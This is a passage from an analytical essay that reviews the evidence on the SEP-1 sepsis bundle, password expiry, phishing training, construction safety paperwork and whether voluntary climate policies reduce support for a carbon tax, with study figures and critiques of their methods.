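CMS applied a stronger incentive to sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Its Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) dates from 2015. OR Manager (2025) lists the main requirements: blood cultures to identify the infection, broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours of onset, rapid fluids, and drugs to raise blood pressure if fluids don't. Broad-spectrum antibiotics kill many kinds of bacteria, so doctors can start them before they know the cause. But patients who get them unnecessarily still risk side effects, and heavy use helps resistant bacteria spread.

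Hospitals at first only had to report how often they followed the bundle. In 2023 CMS announced that compliance would count towards its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme, which adjusts Medicare payments based on performance. The start date is fiscal year 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *SEP-1 does not affect mortality, study suggests*. In the multitask model, linking payment to compliance raises the reward for the measured task.

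The evidence that SEP-1 saves lives is thin. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, 2025) reviewed 17 studies, all observational. According to a summary by epocrates, 12 compared patients whose care followed the bundle with patients whose care did not, and the other five compared deaths before and after hospitals adopted SEP-1. Five of the 12 found significantly fewer deaths with compliance. Only one of the before-and-after studies found a significant fall, and it took place at a single centre that had introduced a quality improvement programme alongside the bundle. It also did not account for the trend in deaths beforehand.

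Barbash and colleagues ran the most informative of the before-after studies, comparing what happened in a single health system after SEP-1 began with a projection of the earlier trend. Some of the steps doctors took did change, according to Watkins (2021) in *Adherence to the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management Bundle (SEP-1)*. 2 Minute Medicine's *SEP-1 sepsis management bundle not associated with improved mortality* (2025) reports a difference in mortality of 0.1%, with a confidence interval from -0.9% to 1.1%. That interval is wide enough to include an important effect in either direction. More than 1.7 million Americans get sepsis each year, so a fall of 0.9 percentage points among all of them would mean about 15,000 fewer deaths.

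The studies that compare compliant with non-compliant care have the same flaw as the Medicare study of pneumonia. Chanu Rhee and colleagues reviewed the detailed records of 590 patients for *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, published in 2025. Patients whose care did not comply tended to be older and to have more underlying illnesses. They were also more likely to be confused, to have no fever, or to need an urgent procedure such as a breathing tube. These features make sepsis harder to recognise and treat on schedule, and many of them also make death more likely. Once the researchers adjusted for them, the apparent benefit of compliance disappeared. Larger studies use databases that lack most of this information, so they may well have attributed survival to the bundle when it was due to patients having a simpler illness.

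Researchers also can't learn from studies of deaths whether SEP-1 has led doctors to give more unneeded antibiotics. They would have to follow everyone doctors suspected of having sepsis. As with pneumonia, counting only confirmed cases would leave out the people most likely to get unneeded antibiotics, those who seemed to have sepsis but didn't.

Supporters of the bundle can still argue that it helps some hospitals, because these results don't fully rule that out. A clinician who commented on Ford's review for McMaster PLUS, a service that rates new medical research, pointed to early evidence of lower mortality with SEP-1, but complained that emergency doctors had no say in such measures. Mark Metersky, who advised CMS on pneumonia, defended the four-hour rule to O'Reilly by saying that patients had once waited six to ten hours for antibiotics and some had died of the delay. Sepsis patients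 in slow hospitals could face similar delays. A target could help in those hospitals and achieve nothing in hospitals that were already quick, and a national average would mostly reflect the quick ones. But this is a better argument for helping the slow hospitals than for paying every hospital according to its compliance.

In October 2023 the Infectious Diseases Society of America, which had recommended the four-hour limit 20 years earlier, joined five other professional bodies in asking CMS to retire SEP-1 and judge hospitals on outcomes instead. CMS has since added one outcome measure. Under a July 2026 rule, it will count how many sepsis patients return to hospital within 30 days, and the results will affect payments from fiscal year 2030, according to *CMS finalizes 2.3% hospital pay bump, mandatory joint replacement model* in Becker's Hospital Review. The readmission rate is a poor substitute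 for the death rate, because patients who die in hospital can't be readmitted.

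## Password rules and phishing training in cybersecurity

The effects of the pneumonia and sepsis rules were hard to measure, largely because nobody had randomly assigned hospitals to follow them. Employers can test computer security rules more easily because they can randomly assign staff to groups and log every click. Researchers have run such experiments on one item on almost every security checklist, training staff to recognise fraudulent emails. They have also used old password records to test another item, requiring people to change their passwords regularly. Both measures helped less than their advocates had hoped.

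### Forced password changes

A password expires when the system makes its owner replace it, often every two or three months. The practice goes back at least to a US Department of Defense guideline from 1985. Its main purpose is to lock out someone who has secretly obtained a password, since the stolen one stops working at the next change. When computers were slower, cracking a password could take months, so a regular change might also come before the attacker finished. Even defenders of expiry accept that it doesn't help against a thief who does all the damage on the first day. If thefts happen at random times and passwords last 90 days, the thief has 45 days on average before the change.

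In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) published what they believed to be the first measurement of how well password expiry keeps attackers out. They obtained 51,141 old passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months. The accounts gave access to email and payroll, so their owners had good reason to choose passwords carefully.

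The university had stored each password only as a hash, a scrambled form that can't be directly read back into the original. The researchers spent months guessing passwords and comparing the hashes of their guesses with the stored ones, and recovered 31,075 passwords. For 7,752 accounts, they then knew an old password and had the hash of a later one to attack.

They then wrote a program that imitates the small edits people make to an old password, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2" or moving the digits to the front. They used four-fifths of the accounts to determine which edits the program should try first, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The most successful single edit changed a "1" to a "2".

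The program found the later password in 41% of accounts using up to three edits in a row, and successes took less than three seconds on average. Those figures apply to an attacker who can test guesses freely, for example against a stolen encrypted file. A login page usually locks after a few wrong attempts, but an attacker using a shorter list of 50 edits could still break into 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average, or 13% if limited to five guesses.

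The 41% figure leaves out accounts for which the researchers never recovered a usable old password, and whose owners may have been more careful. If the attack had failed on all of those accounts, the share would still be about 31%. The program also tried only a limited set of edits, so a real attacker might do better.

These results show that expiry has a much smaller benefit than it seems to have in theory, though they don't show that it is useless, since the attack failed in most accounts. The benefit also has to be weighed against side effects that the study couldn't measure. Earlier surveys had found that frequent changes led people to write passwords down or choose very simple ones. Zhang and colleagues couldn't check whether expiry led to simpler passwords, because they had no accounts without expiry to compare.

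The researchers found a sign that two common password rules, content requirements and regular expiry, may work against each other. When they ranked accounts by estimated password strength, the attack broke 54% of the weakest fifth and 22% of the next fifth, but 40% to 44% of each of the three strongest fifths. One possible explanation they offer is that people who have worked hard on a good password don't want to invent another three months later. If so, stricter rules about what a password must contain would make expiry even less useful. They say this needs further testing.

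### The reversal in US guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets rules for logging in to US government services, eventually came to oppose password expiry. An earlier edition of its guidelines advised that services "should not" require periodic changes. NIST explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and often just increase a number in the old one. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibits the practice, saying services "shall not" require periodic changes, but still requires them to force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

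The same edition forbids rules that require a mix of character types. It requires passwords to have at least 15 characters when they are the only protection, and to be checked against a list of common and stolen passwords. Zhang and colleagues had suggested a similar trade, in which users would choose a much stronger password and it would no longer expire. Dropping a weak rule may make people more willing to accept a better one.

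Fifteen years passed between the North Carolina study and the outright ban, perhaps partly because organisations treat each other's habits as evidence. Slashdot's *Frequent Password Changes Are the Enemy of Security, FTC Technologist Says* reports that Lorrie Cranor questioned the advice to change passwords often while at the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016. The social media staff told her it must be good advice because the commission changed its own passwords every 60 days. She took the matter to the chief information officer, who asked for research, and she supplied the 2010 study.

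Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, surveyed 41 security professionals in 2019 and found that experts, too, still considered it harmful not to change passwords, despite NIST's advice.

### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or typing their password into a fake website. Many employers send staff harmless imitations and show anyone who clicks a page that explains the mistake, a practice called embedded training. The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations run these simulations every month, alongside a yearly security course.

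*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider. The provider randomly divided staff into five groups of about 3,950 and sent them eight simulated phishing emails between January and October 2023, at most one a month. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, people who clicked got either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, which was either general or based on the email they had just received, depending on their group.

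The table gives the percentage of recipients who clicked. The last column is a simple average of the four training groups.

| Subject of the email | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Shared document | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Document to sign | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0 | 6.8 |
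| Building evacuation | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Dress code | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Vacation policy | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| **Average** | **13.8** | **12.0** |

The difference before rounding is 1.7 percentage points. After adjustment for the type of email, the month and earlier failures, the odds of clicking with training were 0.905 times those in the control group (confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The four kinds of training all averaged between 11.9% and 12.2%, which suggests the format made little difference.

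The value of a 1.7-point reduction depends on the attack. If a criminal emails ten employees and needs only one to click, the average rates imply that training cuts the chance of success from about 77% to 72%. If the criminal emails all 19,789 employees, training prevents about 340 clicks but leaves nearly 2,400, so an attack that needs only one click would still succeed. Preventing those 340 clicks would be worthwhile, however, if each one led to a separate theft.

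Training can hardly work if people don't read it, and staff closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the format. They stayed for less than a minute in more than three-quarters of sessions and completed only 24%. Ho and colleagues think that staff regard security as secondary to their work. Fatigue doesn't seem to be the reason, because people were about as likely to finish a repeat session as their first. The design also misses people who haven't clicked yet, many of whom later will. About 10% of staff clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth.

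The 1.7-point figure is an intention-to-treat estimate. Dividing it by the share who completed the training would not give the effect of reading the material, because people who closed the page immediately may still have learned that the email was a test. The control group's error page could also have made a few people suspicious, which would slightly reduce the measured benefit.

People who completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who were offered one but didn't finish it. But they chose to finish, so they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues reply that if carefulness explained the whole difference, people who finished the pages of tips should also have done better than those who didn't, and they did not. This is reasonable, but finishing the interactive exercise required answering every question, and fewer people did it, so they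 may have been a more careful group than those who finished the tips. Only a trial that got a random group of staff to finish the exercise could settle the question.

The yearly course did no better. Everyone had to take it, so the researchers compared staff by how long ago they had completed it, and found no significant link between that time and clicking. This makes it unlikely that the course gives protection that fades over the year, the pattern earlier research on quiz scores would predict. The comparison can't rule out a small, lasting benefit shared by all staff.

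### Studies with larger and smaller effects

Embedded training did no better in other randomized workplace trials. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study by Daniele Lain and colleagues with about 14,000 employees, found that 801 people in the training group clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 without training. An earlier trial by Deanna Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference.

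Lain and colleagues' later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), did find a small improvement. However, Ho and colleagues point out that people who only received an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well. If that result holds elsewhere, the useful part of training is the reminder, and employers could omit the teaching material.

Much of the older research is more favourable to training. Volunteers in laboratory studies often spent several minutes on the material, and in one study they spent 15. These studies show that training can work on people who pay attention, but most hospital staff in San Diego did not. Field studies by Kumaraguru and colleagues and by Hillman and colleagues found that employees clicked less over time, but according to Ho and colleagues, these studies had no true control group.

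Without a control group, the choice of emails can produce almost any trend. An employer that sent the San Diego vacation email in January and the login email in June would see clicks fall from about 31% to 3% without training anybody. Siadati and colleagues analyzed 19,000 employees, using a statistical model to account for differences between emails, and concluded that training helped people resist the more persuasive ones. Their analysis deserves more weight than a simple trend, but employees were not randomly assigned to go without training. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) addresses differences in email difficulty more directly, using a NIST difficulty scale in a study of about 4,000 people at a financial technology firm.

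*Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) describes the value of phishing simulations as hotly debated. But the randomized trials of employees at work provide little evidence that the usual short training page has a large benefit.

### Advice without priorities

Password expiry and phishing training are two items in a large body of security advice. Redmiles and colleagues collected 1,264 online documents about security and privacy and found 374 separate recommendations for ordinary users. They asked security professionals how effective each one was and 1,586 members of the public how easy it would be to follow.

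The experts rated 89% of the 374 recommendations as effective. They placed 118 among the top five things a person should do, while the public put 146 in its top three. The two groups' priorities had little or nothing in common. Each recommendation went to only three experts, so a typical expert judged about 27 and couldn't compare the full set. That may partly explain why the experts put so many in the top five, but a user who looks for advice online faces the same problem, since each article presents only some of the recommendations.

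The ratings are opinions about effectiveness, and the experts' view of password changes shows that such opinions can be out of date. Redmiles and colleagues want researchers to measure how much each recommendation reduces risk and to promote only a few of the best. They also cite the idea of a "compliance budget", a limit on the effort people will put into security. If the limit is real, adding a weak item to a list takes up people's time and may also lead them to skip a stronger one.

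Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because following it takes effort worth far more than the losses it would prevent. The people who write the advice don't have to make that effort themselves, so they have little reason to keep the advice short. If an organisation with 20,000 staff makes everyone change passwords four times a year, and each change takes five minutes, the changes take about 6,700 hours a year, roughly the working time of four people.

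These hours come mostly from ordinary work, so they are lost in addition to any safety work that the rule displaces. In Microsoft's *A Fresh Perspective on Internet Security*, Herley accepts that strong passwords are harder to guess, but says it is unclear whether the benefit outweighs the effort.

His argument is less convincing in a workplace. A nurse who ignores security advice may save herself a few minutes while exposing thousands of patients' records, so a choice that is rational for her may be bad for the hospital. The hospital therefore has a reason to insist on some precautions, but when choosing them it should still consider how much of her time they take.

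### Does training displace better protection?

The main technical alternative is phishing-resistant login. A security key, for example, holds a secret that never leaves the device and responds only to the genuine website, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. Password managers that fill in a password only at the correct web address offer some of the same protection. NIST requires phishing-resistant login at the highest of its three security levels and requires services to offer it at the middle one.

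Ho and colleagues argue that organisations with limited resources would probably get more from tools such as security keys than from training. This is plausible, since the tools still work when someone is tired or in a hurry. But they protect against only certain attacks. A security key won't stop an employee from downloading harmful software, for example. The researchers also acknowledge that these tools can be awkward to use.

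Their trial doesn't show that training displaced any of this. They cite research on the money, time and stress that phishing simulations involve, but don't say how much the hospital spent on training or what it would otherwise have bought. Staff spent little time on the embedded pages. At an average of a minute each, the 15,332 sessions would have taken about 256 hours, while a half-hour yearly course would take the same workforce nearly 9,900 hours. If the course achieves nothing, it is safety clutter, which is activity in the name of safety that doesn't make work safer.

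If a hospital dropped its phishing course, the staff hours saved wouldn't go towards setting up security keys, because nurses and accountants don't install login systems. Training would displace technical protection only if it used the security team's money or time, or led managers to think they had already dealt with phishing. Ho and colleagues note that organisations run training partly to satisfy regulators and insurers, so a hospital may have to pay for it regardless of the evidence. An insurer could test for displacement by letting a random half of its clients choose phishing-resistant login in place of training, then comparing the two halves on how many adopted it and how many later made claims.

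### Why researchers could test these rules

Both rules apply to thousands of people who repeat the same task while computers record what they do. Zhang and colleagues could study passwords years after people had chosen them. In San Diego, the researchers calculated that about 2,100 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, and one employer could supply nearly twice that number. Because the phishing was simulated, they also knew which emails people should catch. Each email was a seeded fault, an error planted on purpose to see whether people catch it, and teams that develop AI could be tested in a similar way.

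In their talk *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, Dameff and Mirian (2025), two of the trial's researchers, urge their field to treat security research like medical research and always measure outcomes. Outcomes are harder to measure than clicks. The San Diego trial didn't record whether people would have gone on to enter a password, or whether training made them quicker to report a suspicious email, which could protect their colleagues. Neither study counted actual break-ins. If 2% of organisations suffered a serious phishing breach each year and training prevented a tenth of these, a one-year trial would need about 73,000 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

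## Safety paperwork in construction

Researchers on building sites have asked people what safety paperwork takes them away from, and have watched them at work, but they have rarely counted injuries. The phishing trial in San Diego, by contrast, measured how training affected clicks without measuring what the hospital gave up to provide it.

Much of this research relies on a distinction that Rae and Provan (2019) draw in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. Safety work is whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as holding briefings, filling in risk assessments and auditing sites. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Safety work may help prevent injury, but Rae and Provan argue that it is primarily a performance. Organisations can't easily show that an injury didn't happen, so they offer evidence of safety work instead. In the multitask model, the paperwork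 is the task that an employer can measure.

### How clutter builds up

The term "safety clutter" comes from a 2018 paper by Rae and three colleagues, who included procedures, documents and roles as well as activities that don't make operational work safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, summarise the three sources that the 2018 paper identified:

- Duplication: several activities do the same job, and the extra ones add nothing.
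- Generalisation: a rule spreads beyond the setting where it makes sense, as when office staff have to follow protocols for high-risk field work.
- Over-specification: a simple precaution gathers so much detail that it becomes a bureaucratic burden.

A generic checklist involves generalisation by design, so some of its items will probably be clutter for almost every team that uses it.

When safety documents are too detailed, firms may add shorter ones that duplicate them. Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people from Australian contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies. An employers' representative described "safe work method statements", which set out how a crew will do a hazardous job, of 60 to 90 pages. Firms knew that nobody read them, so they also gave workers a short risk-assessment card covering the same hazards.

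Safety tasks are also easier to add than to remove. An accident or an outside audit can prompt a firm to add a form, but little prompts it to check whether an old form still helps. A company in Lim and colleagues' study kept its journey form for drivers even after it could track every vehicle in real time. One regulator said that firms are afraid to change old procedures in case an accident follows and someone blames the change.

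Small additions can build up to a large burden. If a firm has five incidents a year, adds a two-minute daily check after each one, and never removes any, then after ten years its staff will spend 100 minutes a day on 50 checks.

### What people on site describe

Raheemy and colleagues wanted a way to identify clutter in particular tasks. They held three focus groups, each about seven hours long, with 29 construction safety experts. One researcher then spent about 200 hours on 11 active sites in the United States, following crews through whole shifts and talking with 26 people, mostly supervisors and crew leaders. Site workers in an earlier pilot had found it hard to discuss clutter in the abstract, so the researcher asked people about whatever task they were doing.

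Raheemy and colleagues divide clutter into two forms. Conditional clutter is waste that better design or delivery of a useful activity could fix. Pure clutter is waste that no change of delivery would fix, because the effort rests on a false assumption or no longer fits the work. Raheemy and colleagues sort these into four families, with 11 types in total.

| Form | Family | What goes wrong | Example |
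|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Excessive | The task has more steps or repeats than it needs | An online hazard analysis takes 45 minutes, and many of its steps don't apply to the job |
| Conditional | Irrelevant | The wrong people do it, at the wrong time or place, or nobody uses the result | A welder has to attend training on subjects unrelated to his work |
| Conditional | Inaccessible | People can't reach or find useful information | Lessons from past incidents sit in quarterly PDFs, where a search returns hundreds of hits |
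| Pure | Invalid | The task rests on a false assumption or is out of date | New staff get training on work that the job no longer involves |

The labels apply to particular features of an activity rather than the whole activity. One person complained that because management wanted high numbers, they received a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read. This suggests that the firm should stop pushing for more reports but could keep the reporting system.

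One worker spent more than an hour and a half each morning on four forms: a hazard assessment, a dropped-object sheet, a fall-protection plan and a harness sheet. That would be about 15% of a ten-hour shift. Another described three meetings, the first at 6:25, before the job started at 9:25. A supervisor said that one crew had heard about the danger of heat in three meetings on the same day, for the same task.

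These accounts are good evidence of how people experience safety paperwork and what they feel it keeps them from doing, but not of how common such cases are, because Raheemy and colleagues chose sites and people for variety. The experts also came from the membership of the Construction Safety Research Alliance, which supported the study and wants to remove clutter.

A more serious problem is that the study identifies clutter mainly by asking people whether they think a task helps, though clutter is defined as work that doesn't improve safety. Suppose a check prevents a death once in every 10,000 uses. Someone who does it four times a day, 250 days a year, would see it prevent a death about once in ten years, and might reasonably call it a waste of time. But the firm should keep the check if spending that time on something else would prevent less harm. Raheemy and colleagues don't claim to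 have measured effects on safety, and they say a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries needs more evidence.

### Whose time the paperwork takes

As with phishing training, whether safety paperwork displaces better measures depends partly on who fills it in. When a bricklayer spends an hour on forms, most of that hour would otherwise have gone to laying bricks, but a safety adviser might have spent it checking scaffolds.

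The clearest examples of displacement concern safety staff and supervisors. One contractor told Lim and colleagues that in some weeks he might spend 70% of his time on administration and 30% on site. He could spend a week or two preparing management plans that nobody opened for three or four months. Another had nine audits in 20 days and described taking four safety staff off site to deal with paperwork, which meant he lost their influence on how people worked.

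The 70% is one person's estimate for his busier weeks. Not all of that administration is clutter, since some of it presumably involves arranging training or ordering equipment. The interviews also don't show how many of these hours would otherwise have been spent on site visits, or how much harm those visits would have prevented.

### Banning a safety card

Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, tested removing a safety task in a trial on an Australian infrastructure project with about 80 workers, 30 to 40 of them on site each day. The task was the "Take 5", a card on which workers tick off general precautions and list hazards before starting a job. The same card is used for any job, so it is a generic checklist in the strict sense.

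After three months of observation, site managers enforced the cards for two weeks, made them optional, banned them, and then made them optional again. Workers handed in an average of 101 cards a day during enforcement and about 9 and 11 a day in the two optional periods. Managers reported none during the ban. If a card takes five minutes, as workers thought the name implied, 101 cards take more than eight hours of work a day.

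A researcher watched for signs of what the study calls heedfulness, such as wearing ear protection or acting as a lookout for a colleague. None of these measures changed between enforcement and the ban. The researcher also never saw anyone change a plan because of filling in a card, although workers did change plans for other reasons, such as realising they needed a different tool.

The way people used the cards helps explain this. Many filled them in before reaching the site, several at a time, and some completed them for a whole group. Workers often listed precautions they didn't take and left out ones they did. No one said the card was helping them at the time. Some thought it might help novices or people doing riskier work, but the people doing riskier work didn't find it helpful either.

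Havinga and colleagues conclude emphatically that the cards don't improve safety. They have strong evidence that workers didn't use the cards as intended, but weaker evidence that the cards had no effect. They placed each of 40 behaviours in a broad band, such as 21 to 50 sightings or more than 50, so a behaviour could become half as common without changing band. Some of the 40, including using humour and eating, have little obvious connection with accidents. The researchers studied one site, did not count injuries, and did not continue long enough to test whether novices slowly learn about hazards from the cards.

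Workers misused the cards even though, according to Havinga and colleagues, conditions were close to ideal: workers had agreed how to use the cards, managers believed in them and a researcher was watching. Even if the cards would work when filled in properly, this misuse matters to a firm deciding whether to require them, because the firm would get it too.

The ban also showed that removing a form doesn't necessarily free the time it took. One crew, about to start a risky and unfamiliar job, filled in cards despite the ban because they didn't want to be blamed if something went wrong. Other workers wrote more on their permits. When a separate trial reduced the use of permits, managers told workers to take more care over the cards. Paperwork that protects people from blame will tend to return in another form unless the blame is removed too. Havinga and colleagues therefore advise firms to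 stop examining the cards after accidents, even if they keep using them.

### Removing rules more widely

The closest thing to a controlled trial with injury figures comes from supermarkets. *The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) compared three groups of ten Australian stores for a year. One group changed nothing, the second dropped every safety procedure that the law didn't require, and the third did the same but also had workshops and help managing the change. Nineteen of the 20 stores that had the choice gave up the monthly "safety pack" of checklists and other paperwork.

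Lost-time injuries, those that keep someone off work, fell significantly in the third group (P = 0.03). Oberg thinks the changes probably caused the drop but accepts that the study doesn't prove it. She doesn't say that the stores were assigned at random. Woolworths paid for her scholarship.

The second group is the better test of removal because nothing else changed there, and Oberg reports no significant fall in its injuries. The workshops may therefore explain the first group's improvement, either alone or together with the removal. The results also do not show that dropping the rules was harmless. Ten stores may have too few serious injuries in a year to reveal a moderate increase, and supermarkets have fewer lethal hazards than building sites.

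The evidence for a larger programme in construction is weaker. Logan Water, whose infrastructure alliance funded the card trial, began removing safety clutter from its Queensland sites with the contractor Downer after a review in 2018. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*, an industry account, reports estimated savings of 20% on site supervision and 5% on the total cost of renewing infrastructure. It also reports better productivity and communication, but gives no injury rates.

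The organisations decided to drop the cards, take generic material out of inductions and morning meetings, and simplify method statements, but to keep permits and use them cautiously. New or complex projects still get the traditional system, and only contractors with a good record and a mature approach to safety qualify for the lightest one. These restrictions are sensible, but they make the results harder to generalise, because the sites with the least paperwork are also the most likely to be safe already.

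Saving supervisors' time by removing clutter also does not necessarily improve safety. It reverses some displacement if they spend that time checking dangerous work, but if the company employs fewer supervisors instead, the company saves money without making anyone safer.

All three studies involved Griffith University, where Rae works. He helped define safety clutter, co-wrote the card study and helped supervise the supermarket study. The findings may still be right, but a trial by researchers who expected the paperwork to work would be a useful check.

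### The case for paperwork

Rae and Provan think safety work can be necessary even when it prevents no injuries, because without it an organisation couldn't convince others that it was doing enough for safety, and so couldn't carry on its main business. A builder who refuses to produce the forms a client requires may lose the contract.

Written records also help people hold a firm to account. If a scaffold collapses, a dated inspection form helps to establish whether anyone checked it and who knew about a fault. But union representatives told Lim and colleagues that employers use signed procedures to blame workers after an accident. According to Safeguard's *What is safety clutter, really?*, participants in the Australian research thought defensive paperwork gave firms little real legal protection. One contractor pointed out that if a firm's own rules require a written record, a worker who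 does the check but forgets the form puts the firm in breach. The researchers did not compare these opinions with the results of prosecutions.

Paperwork also preserves information between crews, which matters in an industry where a subcontractor's staff may work for three firms in a week. A new crew can read the permit to find out which cables are live, even if the previous crew has left. An odd-looking rule may also be the only remaining record of what a firm learned from a death years ago. Raheemy and colleagues observe that safety clutter often began as a solution to an earlier problem, and a manager who arrived later may not know whether the original danger has gone.

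Some documents probably prevent deaths. Raheemy and colleagues cite research which found that serious construction injuries arise mainly where a work plan is missing or ignored, or where direct protection against the hazard is missing or inadequate. Critics of clutter can use this finding to argue for less form-filling and more checking of controls. But work plans are often documents, so a firm that cuts paperwork indiscriminately could remove plans whose absence the research links to serious injuries.

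RMIT University's *Decluttering occupational health and safety management systems* warns against removing clutter without evidence that doing so won't have unintended consequences. The project behind it ended in December 2025 with a tool for mapping safety processes, according to SHINe's *2025 in review*. Such a map can show that three forms collect the same information, but not whether the third sometimes helps people catch a mistake in the first two. The Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Decluttering Safety* outlines field experiments to measure what happens when firms remove clutter.

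Injuries alone would be a poor measure in such experiments, because a doubling of the risk could easily go unnoticed. People on Logan Water's sites work up to 600,000 hours a year. At a made-up rate of five lost-time injuries per million hours, that means three injuries a year on average, and chance alone would produce six or more in about one year out of twelve.

Researchers could instead drop one form at randomly chosen sites and send observers to check whether the protection it concerns, such as a harness or a trench support, is in place. If protection were missing on 10% of jobs, they would need to inspect about 680 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, and more to allow for differences between sites. They should also record how supervisors use the time saved and whether workers start writing the same things on another form.

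## Whether voluntary measures weaken support for stronger rules

A voluntary measure can reduce political support for a stronger rule. Researchers have tested for this effect mainly in environmental policy. In several surveys, people became less willing to back a tax or a ban once a gentler measure was available. Other surveys found no such effect, and a few found that people became more willing. Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people say they would support, which can differ from what legislators pass.

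### A carbon tax and a green-energy default

A carbon tax charges for each ton of carbon dioxide released. Experts widely regard it as the most effective way to cut emissions, but it raises prices for voters. A green-energy default, in which electricity suppliers automatically enrol customers in a renewable plan but let them switch, costs people almost nothing.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on this pair of policies in 2019. In one, 201 Americans on a paid survey site read about the default and a tax of $40 a ton, then imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The other half could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second, even though the second group could adopt both policies.

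The table shows the percentage of people who would adopt the carbon tax. In the last three rows, the researchers changed the order of the questions instead of the options.

| Who took part and what they read | People compared | Tax alone, or tax first | Default also on offer, or default first | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online panel | 201 | 70 | 55 | 0.025 |
| Online panel, repeat of the same test | 401 | 72 | 63 | 0.069 |
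| Online panel, with the tax's costs stressed | 399 | 46 | 38 | 0.114 |
| Online panel, with the tax's costs stressed | 402 | 45 | 26 | <0.001 |
| Online panel, with a pension default instead | 400 | 44 | 44 | 0.91 |
| Online panel, order varied | 409 | 61 | 43 | <0.001 |
| Policy-school alumni, order varied | 321 | 76 | 59 | 0.001 |
| Online panel, order varied | 379 | 70 | 60 | 0.064 |

Excluding the pension default, support fell by 8 to 19 points, with a simple average of about 14. Individually, three of the seven falls could be due to chance, but chance is a poor explanation for support falling all seven times. The size of the effect is much less certain, because support fell by 8 points in one test that stressed the tax's costs and by 19 in another that was nearly identical.

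Considering a pension default, which enrols workers in a savings plan unless they opt out, did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so the results can't be explained simply by a dislike of adopting two policies at once. It did reduce support for higher social security contributions, a stronger policy on the same subject, from 59% to 41%. The order of the questions alone can't explain the results either, because support for the green-energy default stayed at around 86% when people considered the tax first.

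The alumni came from Carnegie Mellon University's public policy school, and more than half said they had held jobs that influenced policy. Their support for the tax fell by 17 points, although one might expect people with that background to be harder to sway. Only 641 of the 4,455 alumni contacted completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical of people who work in policy.

The original design probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers told people in the tax-only group that no other policy would replace the tax if they rejected it. Some may have accepted a tax they disliked because the alternative was to do nothing. Real legislators can nearly always choose something milder, so support for the tax in ordinary politics may be lower than 70%. This is less of a problem in the experiments that varied the order, since everyone in them knew that a second policy was coming,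 and support still fell by 17 or 18 points in two of the three.

### Telling people how little the default achieves

People might stop supporting the tax because they overestimate how effective the default is or because they want to avoid the tax's cost. In most of the experiments, participants rated the default as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax is far more effective. In the final experiment, Hagmann and his co-authors tested both explanations by giving some participants more information.

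One group read a warning that green defaults move only some customers to renewable power and that household electricity produces a small part of all emissions, so the policy would have very little effect. In this group, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who had considered the default without the warning (P = 0.024). Support for the default was 79% with the warning and 82% without it. Another group read that governments could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes or pay rebates, and 73% of them supported the tax.

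So both misjudgement and cost seem to matter. Hagmann and his co-authors add that the default reduced support for the tax even among people who already knew the tax was more effective, which a mistake about effectiveness wouldn't explain. They suggest that a cheap solution makes it tempting for people to believe what they would like to be true, and that a plain statement at the moment of decision makes this harder.

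This remedy is easy to apply, and it is the most practical finding in the research. In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (2021), Kaitlin Raimi, who researches environmental behaviour, recommends telling people how a small measure compares with the alternatives. For example, a graphic could show that insulating an attic saves more than turning off lights and that a carbon tax would do more than either. She reports a similar result for geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate. People who hear about it may lose interest in cutting emissions, but telling them that it can't solve the problem alone reduces or removes that effect.

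The evidence for disclosure is still limited. Participants read the warning minutes before they answered, and the experiment didn't test whether its effect lasts or survives an opposing campaign. The data are also consistent with a fall of up to 11 points in support for the default. Even if support doesn't fall, people might put less effort into a measure after hearing that it is weak. That wouldn't matter for a default, which works without any effort, but it could matter for a checklist.

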